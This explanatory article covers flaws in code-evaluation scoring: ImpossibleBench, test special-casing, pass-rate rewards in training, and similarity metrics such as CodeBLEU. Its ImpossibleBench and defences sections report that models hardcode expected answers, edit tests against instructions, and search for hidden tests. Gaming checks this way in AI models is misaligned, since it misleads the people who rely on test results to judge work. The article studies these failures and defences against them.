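The held-out cases are weak because the researchers drew them at random from the original test cases, so they have the same mix of easy and hard inputs as the cases the agent sees. If large inputs usually have the answer 0 in the visible cases, they usually have it in the held-out cases too. A rule of thumb that gives wrong answers on 5% of the cases in such a pool has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing ten random held-out cases. SpecBench's held-out tests check something different from the visible ones, so code can pass every visible test and fail most of the held-out ones. This gap is harder to create with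 a contest problem, which usually requires one calculation and has no separate features to combine.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* avoids having to separate shortcuts from honest mistakes by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. One problem is to count the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have equally many even and odd digits. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test changes the expected answer to 3. A correct function fails this test, so any program that passes must have departed from the specification.

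The benchmark has two kinds of altered task. "One-off" tasks change a single expected answer, and "conflicting" tasks add a check that contradicts an existing one. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest problems.

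Models got some of these passes without hardcoding, by editing the tests, changing how the program compares values, or making a function return different results on repeated calls. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, while Claude models mostly edited the tests despite instructions not to. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt, but 1% with a prompt telling it to stop and report flawed tests.

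The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tasks by confirming that neither the original repair nor an empty one could pass them. This check can't detect a broken test file, because everything fails on it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found broken files in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. A model that tries to cheat may still fail these tasks, so cheating rates that include them could be too low.

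More recent figures come from Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, who tested three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench version in November 2026:

| Model | One-off tasks passed | All impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 21.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 2.8% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 1.7% |

Every pass came from special-casing. No model passed a conflicting task, where a single stored answer can't satisfy both checks. The larger and smaller models both cheated far less than Sonnet 5.5, so cheating does not simply rise or fall with ability. These rates also don't show a trend since GPT-5, because Ghosh used different prompts and tools.

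A high rate of shortcuts on impossible tasks doesn't mean that ordinary scores are inflated by the same amount, because a model gains little by special-casing a problem it can solve. If it solves 80% of a benchmark without shortcuts and uses them to pass a fifth of the rest, its score rises by 4 points. Sonnet 5.5 solved 29 of the 30 unaltered problems that Ghosh gave it, which leaves almost no room for inflation.

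The treatment of shortcuts can matter much more on harder tests, near the limit of a model's ability. METR (2026), which estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR treats the measurement as highly uncertain, and its figures cover every kind of cheating.

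Partial credit reduces the reward for this shortcut. The digit-counting problem has six checks, one of which was altered. If each counts as a test, an honest function scores 5 out of 6, or 83%, and special-casing the altered check adds 17 points. With pass/fail scoring, the same change raises the score from 0 to 100%. Partial credit loses this advantage when a model can't solve the problem at all, because every hardcoded answer then adds to the score.

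### Special-casing in rebuilt packages

On realistic tasks that a model could in principle solve, the best check is to have people read the code. Jin and colleagues did this for LEGO-REPO, where the tests that grade a rebuilt package also serve as its specification. Two annotators read 120 packages from the system with the library of reusable components and 120 from the system without it, not knowing which system had built each package. They recorded special-casing if even one graded check passed because of a stored value, a branch for a particular input, or a value copied from the test.

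The audit found special-casing in 5 of the packages built with the library (4.2%) and 9 of those built without it (7.5%). The 95% confidence intervals (1.8% to 9.4% and 4.0% to 13.6%) overlap heavily, so the audit doesn't establish that the library reduces special-casing. It does suggest that most packages get their scores in other ways, even though the tests are visible.

The percentages count a package with one hardcoded check among hundreds the same as one that hardcodes everything, so they don't show how much of the score came from stored answers. To bound the effect, Jin and colleagues considered giving zero to all five special-cased packages built with the library and to one further package that was only a stub. This would lower the system's average score in the sample by at most 0.05. The bound doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample contains only packages that scored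 above zero with both systems.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to hide the scoring tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, this cut the rate of successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored those scores and prevented the models from editing the tests, but they could still write code that special-cased them.

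Models must also have no access to the hidden tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested tried to recover the answers to hard problems, including by searching for hidden tests.

If the grader creates test inputs only after the model has finished, the model cannot find them beforehand. The grader can pick random inputs, run both the submission and the reference solution on them, and compare the results. ProgramBench comes close to this. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes how an agent wrote the benchmark's tests by exploring the original program. But those tests stay fixed, so a later model could learn them if they leaked.

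Fresh inputs require a reference solution that can run during grading. The evaluator also has to ignore harmless differences, such as the time of day in a log message, and give every submission the same inputs so that scores are comparable. The inputs also need a sensible mix. On random years, the February function with four stored answers still scores about 76%, because it returns 28 for nearly every year. Using equal numbers of leap years and ordinary years would lower its score to about 50%.

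Random inputs also tend to miss rare cases. Suppose another function treats every fourth year as a leap year and omits the exception for century years. It is wrong in only 3 years out of 400, so it has a 93% chance of passing a test of ten random years. An evaluator who cares about this rule has to include a year such as 2100 on purpose.

Held-out tests that combine features catch code whose features work only in isolation, but they take more work to write. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the specification has to make clear that each tested combination should work. With these tests, a small fault can also lower the score a lot. If each of the ten features has one test, a single broken feature removes 10% of the score, but if each pair has one test, that feature fails nine of the 45 tests and removes 20%. Reporting the two pass rates separately, as Zhao and colleagues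 do, at least shows readers where the failures are.

Testing properties of the output avoids the need for stored answers. For a sorting function, a grader can check that the output is in order and contains exactly the items in the input. Both conditions are necessary. Gabor and colleagues recall an early automatic programming system that had to sort a list and returned an empty one, which passed because the checker tested only the order.

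Property tests are especially useful when a problem has many right answers. In one LiveCodeBench problem, a program must output any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but for one input the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. A program that actually solves the problem will almost never output that pair, while one that hardcodes it passes. A property test would check the conditions instead, which would accept any valid pair and remove the advantage of hardcoding the expected one.

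It is hard to find properties that are both complete and easy to check. In the arithmetic game that Khalifa and colleagues used, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The grader only has to evaluate the expression and confirm that it uses each number once. There is no comparably short test for a compiler. A grader can easily check that the compiled program runs, but it usually needs known answers or a trusted compiler to check that the program does what the source code specifies.

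## High pass rates from programs that are far from correct

A program can score well without storing any answers if its method is wrong in a way that few tests reveal. Suppose a model has to find the smallest number of coins that make up an amount. It writes a function that keeps taking the largest coin that still fits:

```python
def fewest_coins(amount, coins):
    used = 0
    for coin in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
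        used += amount // coin
        amount %= coin
    return used
```

Suppose a function is meant to make change with the fewest coins, and it always takes the largest coin that fits. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, it always gives the right answer. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 it can fail. To make 6, it uses a 4 and two 1s, although two 3s would do. If 18 of 20 tests use American coins and the other two ask for 6 and 10 with coins of 1, 3 and 4, the function passes 90% of the suite, but a programmer would still have to replace its whole method to fix it.

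Another attempt uses a sound method, which works out the answer for every smaller amount and builds on those:

```python
def fewest_coins(amount, coins):
    best = [1]
    for a in range(1, amount + 1):
        best.append(1 + min(best[a - c] for c in coins if c <= a))
    return best[amount]
```

The list should start with 0, because an amount of zero needs no coins. If it starts with 1 instead, every answer is one too high and the function fails all 20 tests. This program is a genuine near-miss, since changing one character would fix it, but it scores 0% while the superficial near-miss scores 90%.

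A method that passes one of the 18 tests with American coins will probably pass the rest. Adding 80 more of these tests would raise the first function's score to 98% without revealing anything new about it.

### How many tests are easy

Real test suites are often lopsided in the same way. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write several programs for each programming problem in three large collections. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it.

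Before the model had any further training, easy tests made up over 90% of the tests for 53% of the problems in TACO, 58% in CodeContests and 57% in PrimeIntellect. The imbalance grew during training because many tests of medium difficulty became easy too.

These figures don't show that half of all problems give misleading scores. If a model solves a problem in 85% of its attempts, every test for that problem counts as easy, and most of the high scores are full passes. Scores are misleading when nearly all the tests are easy but the model still rarely solves the problem. A program that passes only the easy tests then scores close to full marks, because the few tests that could reveal its errors barely affect the score.

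### Brute force that passes 84% of tests

Li and colleagues give an example from a contest problem. The program must replace each number in a grid of whole numbers with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and then divided the enormous product by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time.

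The brute-force program's arithmetic is correct, but its numbers grow too fast. A grid of 100,000 nine-digit entries has a product about 900,000 digits long, which the program has to divide 100,000 times. Storing only remainders modulo 12,345 would keep the numbers small, but an entry that shares a factor with 12,345 (3 × 5 × 823) can't be divided out of a remainder. A fast solution avoids division by multiplying the product of everything before an entry by the product of everything after it, and the brute-force program computes neither of these products.

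Another attempt at the same problem was closer to the reference solution but had a logic error, and it scored lower.

The time limit affects how much credit a brute-force solution can earn. Li and colleagues set the limit at three times the reference solution's running time, but never below 10 seconds or above 30. If the reference takes a tenth of a second, a submission can take 100 times as long and still pass.

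### How often the wrong program scores higher

To see how common such cases are, Li and colleagues collected 392 problems that a model early in its training had attempted 16 times without a full pass. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had found a correct program for each problem. DeepSeek-R1 then compared every failed program with the correct one and labelled its errors. The researchers sorted the labels into the "helpful" and "harmful" groups, which roughly correspond to repairable programs and programs that took the wrong approach.

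For 318 of the problems, the attempts included both repairable programs and programs on the wrong track. In 116 of these (36.5%), the highest-scoring program on the wrong track had a higher pass rate than the highest-scoring repairable one. The pass rate is therefore informative on average, but someone who uses it to choose the most promising failed program will often choose one on the wrong track.

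A model judge assigned the labels, and its instructions could have produced some of this result. They described one harmful category as code that could pass many tests without being correct in general, and they included each program's pass rate. The judge might therefore have called a program harmful partly because of its high score. Li and colleagues repeated the labelling with other instructions and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The share of reversals stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%, and it didn't fall when they hid the pass rate.

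The judges agreed less about which programs were repairable. The number of problems with both repairable failures and failures on the wrong track fell from 318 to between 195 and 270 in the repeats. In the original labelling, 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%) had a program on the wrong track that scored above the average of the 16 attempts and a repairable one that scored below it. The repeats found between 84 and 164 such problems. The lowest count is still more than a fifth of the total, but the original 57% is probably too high.

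### Training on the pass rate

A model trained on pass rates learns to write more programs like the ones that score above average, so these reversals could teach it the wrong methods. To test this, Li and colleagues trained each of three small models twice, once with the pass rate as the reward and once with a reward only for passing every test, and kept the other settings the same.

They used two training methods, GRPO and RLOO. GRPO is the group-average method described earlier. RLOO compares each attempt's score with the average score of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each run had 768 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per step.

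The table gives the percentage of 403 new problems that the trained models solved, with a single attempt and with at least one success in 16:

| Model and method | One attempt, full-pass reward | One attempt, pass-rate reward | Any of 16, full-pass reward | Any of 16, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
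| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, the two rewards gave nearly the same result except on Qwen3-4B, where the full-pass reward was 2.2 points better. With 16 attempts, the full-pass reward was about two points better in every comparison, but two points is only about eight problems. In the first comparison, 15 problems were solved only after training on full passes and 8 only after training on pass rates, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results are good evidence that training on pass rates doesn't help much, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

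Using the pass rate as the reward sped up early training with GRPO, but the lead disappeared. Li and colleagues also tried using it for the first third of the run and then rewarding only full passes, and they tried weighting hard tests more heavily throughout. Neither version consistently beat the plain full-pass reward.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-8B, allowing it to revise each program up to three times. The model scored 29.4% on Codeforces contest problems when trained on the raw pass rate, and 31.6% when trained with a full-pass reward. Training on the raw pass rate also gave worse results on two of the other four benchmarks and slightly better results on the remaining two. But when they corrected for the number of easy tests and added a separate reward for full passes, partial credit beat the full-pass reward on all five benchmarks.

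Their explanation starts with the group average. If ρⱼ is the share of attempts that pass test j, and the suite has K tests, then

average pass rate = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K) / K

One of their examples has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of attempts, and 10 hard ones, each passed by 20%. The average score is (100 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.20) / 110, or 88%. A program that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones scores 82%, while one that passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones scores 50%. Training discourages both because they score below average, but it discourages the second far more, even though that program passed half of the hard tests and the first passed none.

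The second program may be worse. Failing 50 easy tests could mean it has a serious fault as well as a useful idea, and the pass rate can't show which program needs less work.

### Which way the updates push

Li and colleagues also checked directly whether the pass rate moves a model towards correct programs. For each of the 392 problems, they took the model's 16 failed attempts and made one small training update based on their pass rates. They then measured whether the model had become more likely to write the correct program that DeepSeek-R1 had found:

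change = log(probability after the update) − log(probability before it)

A positive number means the update pushed the model towards that program. The researchers call this a gradient probe. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the model's internal numbers.

The changes clustered close to zero. Every attempt failed at least one test, so a reward only for passing every test would have produced no change, and rewarding the pass rate was hardly better on these problems. When the researchers added a reworded copy of the correct program to the 16 attempts and gave it full marks, the probability of the correct program rose noticeably.

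Looking at individual attempts on 20 randomly chosen problems suggested why. Some attempts pushed the model towards the correct program and others pushed it away, often within the same group of 16. These effects largely cancelled out when the training method added them together.

The probe follows only one correct program per problem, so it could miss an update that made the model more likely to write a different correct solution. The comparison with the added copy also favors full passes, since training on a reworded program raises the probability of the original. And many tiny updates could add up to an effect that a single step doesn't show. But the probe's results are consistent with the training results, where the extra credit made little difference in the end.

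All this evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and from methods that compare attempts within a group. Li and colleagues trained only on contest problems in Python. Larger models that work on whole software projects might learn differently from partial credit.

### Repairs that delete the feature

Researchers ran into this problem well before language models could write programs. GenProg, an early system for repairing software automatically, made random edits to a faulty program by deleting, inserting or swapping statements. It kept the versions that did best on a weighted count of passed tests:

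score = a × (old tests still passed) + b × (bug tests now passed)

The old tests check what the program already did correctly, the bug tests expose the fault, and a and b are their weights. Suppose a program has 20 old tests worth one point each and one bug test worth 10. The unrepaired program already scores 20 out of 30. An edit that fixes the bug but breaks five old tests scores 25. That edit might be a useful step, or it might have removed something important.

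A repair system can earn full marks by deleting code. For example, if a photo viewer crashes on damaged captions, the system could stop the crash by deleting the code that reads captions. If no existing test checks captions, the repair passes every test, even though users can no longer see captions on any photo.

In 2015 Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard re-examined the repairs that GenProg and two similar systems had reported as successful. They found that most were wrong and that many simply removed functionality. Errors in the test scripts had also let through repairs that gave wrong outputs on the tests. The researchers then built Kali, which could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as the earlier systems.

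The caption repair passes every test, so requiring a full pass would not have prevented it. To catch it, someone would have to write a test for captions or read the repaired code.

### Rebuilt programs that pass 95% of their tests

Whole programs have more tests and more ways to fail. Yang and colleagues count a rebuilt program in ProgramBench as almost solved if it passes at least 95% of its tests. In their paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, almost solved 3.0% of the 200 programs and fully solved none. On the ProgramBench (2026) leaderboard, updated on 11 May, GPT 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting almost solved 27 programs (13.5%), including one (0.5%) that it fully solved.

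Some of these near-solutions may need little work. The program GPT 5.5 solved was cmatrix, a screen saver that fills a terminal with falling characters. SuanNi reports in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* that Claude Opus 4.7 failed 19 tests on the same program because of two small mistakes. Its version rejected colour names with capital letters and returned the wrong exit code when a colour didn't exist. A programmer could probably have fixed both in minutes. Every ProgramBench suite has at least 224 tests, so Claude's version passed more than 91% of them.

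But a program can reach 95% with a fault that requires a redesign. The median suite has 770 tests, so a program can fail 38 of them and still count as almost solved. Suppose a rebuilt database loses data whenever two users write at once. Only a handful of tests might cover this, but fixing it could mean changing how the database stores everything. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of features that work.

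Programs that passed at least 75% of their tests were also much shorter than the originals, with a median length of 1,173 lines compared with 3,068. Missing features could explain part of the difference, but so could language choice, since models often wrote in Python when the original was in a language that needs more code.

Even passing every test doesn't establish that a program is correct or fast. In a sample of 100 programs, the test suites ran about 80% of the original program's lines on average, but the suite for doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, ran only 13%. The benchmark also doesn't measure speed beyond whether the tests finish, so a brute-force method that would time out on a contest problem can pass every test if the inputs are small.

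On the other hand, requiring a full pass could be too strict if the tests cover obscure behaviour that a model had no reason to try. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. But a documented option can still behave in undocumented ways, and a model has to discover those by experimenting with the original program.

Newer models still show a wide gap between lenient and strict scores. A benchmark on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard divides 36 problems into 196 checkpoints and reports a "core" and a "strict" solve rate. GPT 6 Astra, on its highest listed setting, solved 136 checkpoints by the core measure but only 32 by the strict one. Opus 5.5, on a medium setting, solved 145 and 28, respectively. Opus ranks higher by the core measure but lower by the strict one, so which model scores better can depend on how much credit a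 benchmark gives for incomplete work.

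## Code that resembles the reference but does not work

The second coin function failed all 20 tests, although changing one character would have fixed it. A grader that compared its text with a correct program written the same way would have given it nearly full marks. Scoring resemblance can therefore reveal near-misses that a pass rate doesn't show, but it can also give high marks to code that accomplishes none of the task.

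### Why graders compare text

Comparing a program with a reference solution requires no tests or working installation, and it gives every attempt a score, even fragments that can't run. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, searched for papers since 2021 that had used any of four such measures to evaluate code. They found 93 that used CodeBLEU, the most popular of the four.

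The simplest approach is to count shared tokens, the small pieces that make up code, such as names, numbers and brackets. Suppose this is the reference solution for finding the largest item in a list:

```python
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for x in items:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

One submission is identical except that it has `<` in place of `>`, so it returns the smallest item. Another is correct but sorts the list and takes the last item:

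```python
def largest(items):
    return sorted(items)[-1]
```

A simple score is

token overlap = 2 × tokens in common / (tokens in submission + tokens in reference)

The reference has 27 tokens. The broken copy also has 27 and shares 26 of them, so it scores 52/54, or 96%. The sorting version, which is correct, has 15 tokens and shares 10, so it scores 20/42, or 48%. A stub that always returns 0 has eight tokens, all of which appear in the reference, and scores 46%. The sorting version therefore scores barely higher than the stub and half as high as the broken copy.

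If a model wrote the broken copy from scratch, it is a genuine near-miss. If the task is to repair that copy, a model that returns it unchanged still scores 96%, and the same text is a superficial near-miss because the model has done none of the work. Such a repair consists mostly of finding the faulty character, but the score reflects only how many tokens differ. Subtracting a floor of 96% would reduce the unchanged code's score to zero, but the sorting version's score would be negative.

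Real repairs have this problem too. The survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) describes a study with a median CodeBLEU score above 80%. Most real code changes affect only a few lines, so a model that makes a different small change still produces nearly the same text as the reference.

### From token sequences to learned representations

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, also takes account of order. It looks at n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens, usually for n from 1 to 4. Let pₙ be the share of the submission's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Then

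BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is e^(1 − r/c) when the submission's token count, c, is smaller than the reference's, r, and 1 otherwise. The broken copy gets a BLEU score of 0.90, the sorting version 0.17 and the stub 0.07. The penalty keeps the stub's score low, but it also cuts the sorting version's score by more than half. The sorting version's only matches longer than one token come from its first line, which the stub also has.

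Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, argued that BLEU misses what is distinctive about code, and combined it with three other scores:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × keyword-weighted overlap + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

The keyword-weighted overlap counts single tokens, with words such as `if` and `return` weighted five times as heavily as the rest. For the syntax match, the grader turns each program into a tree showing how its statements and expressions nest, then finds the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the submission. It ignores the leaves, which hold the names. The data-flow match is the share of the reference's links between variables, such as `best` getting its value from `x`, that the submission reproduces.

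Ren and colleagues set all four CodeBLEU weights to 0.25 in their worked example. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives a version with weights of 0.4 for syntax and 0.4 for data flow, so CodeBLEU scores from different papers may not be comparable.

The data-flow match does catch some small errors. Ren and colleagues describe an averaging function that returns the wrong variable. It has a BLEU score of 95.47 out of 100 and a perfect syntax match, but its data flow differs from the reference's. But the syntax and data-flow matches both miss a reversed comparison, because it changes neither the shape of the syntax tree nor where any variable gets its value. With equal weights, the broken copy of `largest` therefore scores (0.90 + 0.98 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.97, which is higher than its BLEU score.

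CodeBLEU was still an improvement by the standard its developers chose. Ten programmers rated generated code from 1 to 5, and CodeBLEU agreed with their ratings better than BLEU or exact matching did. But a programmer who reads code without running it can also miss a reversed comparison.

*CodeBERTScore* (2023) replaces exact matches with learned representations. A language model trained on code converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the code around it, so two names that play the same role should get similar vectors. *OpenClassGen* (2025) sets out the calculation. Precision, P, is the average similarity between each token in the submission and its closest match in the reference. Recall, R, starts from the reference's tokens instead. The usual way to combine them is

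F₁ = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

This makes renamed variables cheap. Unfortunately, `<` and `>` also appear in much the same surroundings, so confusing them may be cheap too.

For repairs to large projects, a grader can compare patches, which list only the changed lines, so that a model earns no credit for the thousands of lines it didn't change. Python's `difflib`, a common tool, finds the longest stretch that two texts share, repeats the search on either side of it, and applies the same formula as the token overlap above. A patch that changes the right line incorrectly can still score close to 1.

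### Wrong programs with high scores

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. The OpenAI researchers calculated BLEU scores for their model's solutions and plotted those that passed the tests separately from those that failed. The two groups overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. The plot covers only four randomly chosen problems and the paper gives no overall figure, so it can't show how often BLEU ranks a wrong program above a right one. The researchers graded the models by running tests instead of using BLEU.

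Some of the overlap is boilerplate that two unrelated programs share because the language requires it, much as the stub shares its first line with the reference. *CrystalBLEU* leaves the most common n-grams out of the count. In the paper's tests, this separated similar programs from dissimilar ones 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as BLEU and an earlier variant for code.

Published scores can hide how little a measure says about failures. *ScienceAgentBench* (2024) has 102 tasks in which a model writes a program to analyse scientific data. It reports the share of tasks solved alongside an average CodeBERTScore, but a program that solves its task automatically gets a similarity of 100. If S is the share solved and B the reported similarity, both out of 100, the failed programs must average

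(B − S) / (100 − S) × 100

The last column applies this formula to four of the benchmark's results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Reported similarity | Similarity of failed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, without running its code | 3.9% | 79.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without running its code | 17.7% | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with debugging | 32.4% | 86.4 | 79.9 |
| o1-preview, with debugging | 42.2% | 88.4 | 79.9 |

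Failed programs from the best model resemble the reference about as much as those from the worst, although the best model solved more than ten times as many tasks. The reported similarity is higher for better models mostly because each success counts as 100. The exception is a third setup, the OpenHands agent, where weaker models' failures averaged as low as 61, perhaps because some runs left no complete program.

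A similarity score near 80 doesn't mean that four-fifths of the work is done, since CodeBERTScore averaged 0.71 when Dristi and Dwyer paired solutions to different problems. The failed science programs may still contain real progress, but the score doesn't show how much. *ScienceAgentBench* reports that most had the right overall structure but missed steps or misused software libraries.

These models are old. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 solved 67.1% of a different set of 85 hard scientific coding tasks. Later work on ScienceAgentBench, such as *AutoSDT* (2025) and *SciNav* (2026), reports the share of tasks solved and the share of programs that run, but not similarity. *From Discussion to Execution* (2026), a study of data science code, still uses CodeBERTScore to measure similarity, alongside both rates.

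### Small edits that change behaviour

Dristi and Dwyer tested the measures on programs that look alike and behave differently. They took 100 pairs of programs that solve the same problem, one slow and one fast. For comparison, they paired solutions to different problems, and they also made small changes to working programs until the result disagreed with the original on all of 1,000 test inputs. They repeated this ten times and averaged the scores:

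| Measure | Same behaviour, written differently | Solutions to different problems | Broken look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

CodeScore is a language model trained to predict how much of a test suite a program would pass. All four measures scored the broken programs above the working ones. CrystalBLEU, the best at distinguishing solutions to different problems, did worst here because a broken look-alike has much more than boilerplate in common with the original.

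Most of the look-alikes are probably genuine near-misses, since undoing one small change would repair them. A high score for them is a reasonable estimate of how much editing they still need. The low scores for working programs are harder to defend because those programs need no editing.

The researchers picked these pairs to be difficult, so the table doesn't show how often models write such programs. A more general result comes from 1,000 pairs in which both programs behave identically. A measure of behaviour should give every pair the same score, but CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore gave higher scores to pairs that looked more alike, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.88.

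Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, flipped operators or altered the control flow in 561 programs and used test suites to confirm that the behaviour had changed. The usual method, cosine similarity between CodeBERT vectors, scored these programs 0.999 for similarity to the originals, while programs with harmless edits, such as a renamed variable, scored 0.998. They recommend measuring the distance between the vectors instead. This lowered the score for unrelated programs from 0.97 to 0.33, but the broken programs (0.76) still scored higher than the harmlessly edited ones (0.69).

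The study also used GPT-4o to judge how similar the programs were. It gave the broken ones 0.62 and the harmlessly edited ones 0.97, a much better separation. But it gave correct programs that differed in complexity only 0.63, so its score did not distinguish a broken copy from a working alternative. Newer models may do better.

Comparisons like these confuse a change in meaning with the amount of rewording, because reversing a meaning usually takes a smaller edit than restating it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined this in written decisions rather than code. In ordinary examples, reversing a decision always moved its vector less than rewording it did. When the study controlled for how many words changed, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The vectors therefore carried some information about meaning, but the amount of rewording usually outweighed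 it. An evaluator still has to grade the outputs that models actually produce, which include both rewrites and small slips.

On short snippets, simple measures can work well. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) compared 23 measures with human judgement on code for security exploits, mostly single lines. For assembly code, edit similarity averaged 0.96 for correct snippets and 0.60 for wrong ones. For Python, the averages were 0.91 and 0.66. There are few ways to write one assembly instruction, so correct answers usually matched the reference exactly. Even so, a Python check that tested for the opposite condition scored 0.94 because it differed from the reference by only one character. A snippet is also only a small part of an exploit, so a match doesn't show that the attack would work.

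### Training on patch similarity

Researchers at Meta used patch similarity as a training reward and got good results. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, wanted to train a model on real repairs from public software projects. They had about 11 million code changes to draw on, but running tests would have required a working installation of each project. They gave the model a description of the fault and the relevant files, and rewarded it according to

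reward = −1 if the format is wrong, otherwise the `difflib` similarity between its patch and the real one

SWE-RL tested its trained model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks from SWE-bench, where a repair counts only if it passes the project's tests. The model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, solved 41.0%, which the researchers believed was the best result for a model of its size. A patch that merely looked right earned nothing, so flaws in the training reward could not inflate the result.

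It is less clear how much of the gain came from the similarity reward. In a simpler trial, with the correct files supplied and one attempt per fault, training raised the score from 5.4% to 34.8%. But the original model put its edits in the required format only 12.2% of the time. If only correctly formatted edits can succeed, it solved about 44% of the faults where it got the format right, compared with 36% for the trained model. Much of the rise therefore came from better formatting. Training didn't necessarily make the model worse at repairs, since the original may have managed the format mainly on easy faults.

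A fairer comparison is with a version of the same model trained to imitate worked examples. It got the format right 96.2% of the time and solved 29.6% of the faults. The model trained with the similarity reward solved 5.2 percentage points more, or 26 more faults.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding only patches that matched the real one exactly. Because the same fault can have many valid repairs, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, and the model improved less than it did with graded similarity. This is good evidence for graded similarity over exact matching. They didn't train a version on test results, so the experiment can't show how rewarding similarity compares with rewarding repairs that work.

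They acknowledge that the reward may discourage working repairs that look different from the real one. Suppose a model makes two attempts at `largest`, the broken copy and the sorting version, and the trainer scores them by token overlap. The scores have an average of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the group-average method gives the broken copy an advantage of +1 and the correct sorting version an advantage of −1.

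Later studies found similar weaknesses. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports that a text-matching reward reduced syntax errors but didn't improve the model's reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training worked better when another model judged whether two patches meant the same thing. Text similarity scores below about 0.5 were unreliable, and the sorting version would fall in that range. Patch similarity therefore looks like a usable training signal when the code can't be run, but a poor substitute for tests.

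### When resemblance is worth measuring

Some evaluations are meant to measure resemblance. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) applies these measures to copied code, where a close match is evidence of plagiarism. In decompilation, which reconstructs source code from a compiled program, similarity to the original source is a convenient sign of quality. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) warns that this similarity doesn't guarantee correct or readable code.

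Similarity can also measure the size of an edit once tests have shown that it works. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) uses it to find repairs that change more than they need to. In two examples, o4-mini fixed a fault with a small patch but renamed some variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. Yet CodeBLEU scored the rewrite as the smaller edit, so the study mainly counts changed tokens instead.

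An evaluator who can't run every submission should still run a sample and compare the results with the similarity scores. The evaluator can pair each passing program with a failing one for the same task and count how often the passing program has the higher similarity. Guessing would give 50%. The three versions of `largest` also give 50%, because the sorting version scores higher than the stub but lower than the broken copy. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) includes a larger check of this kind, comparing test results with CodeBLEU, learned representations and model judges.

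Both programs in a pair should come from the same task. Otherwise easy tasks, where models pass often and tend to write the standard solution, could make a measure look informative even if it can't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones within any single task.

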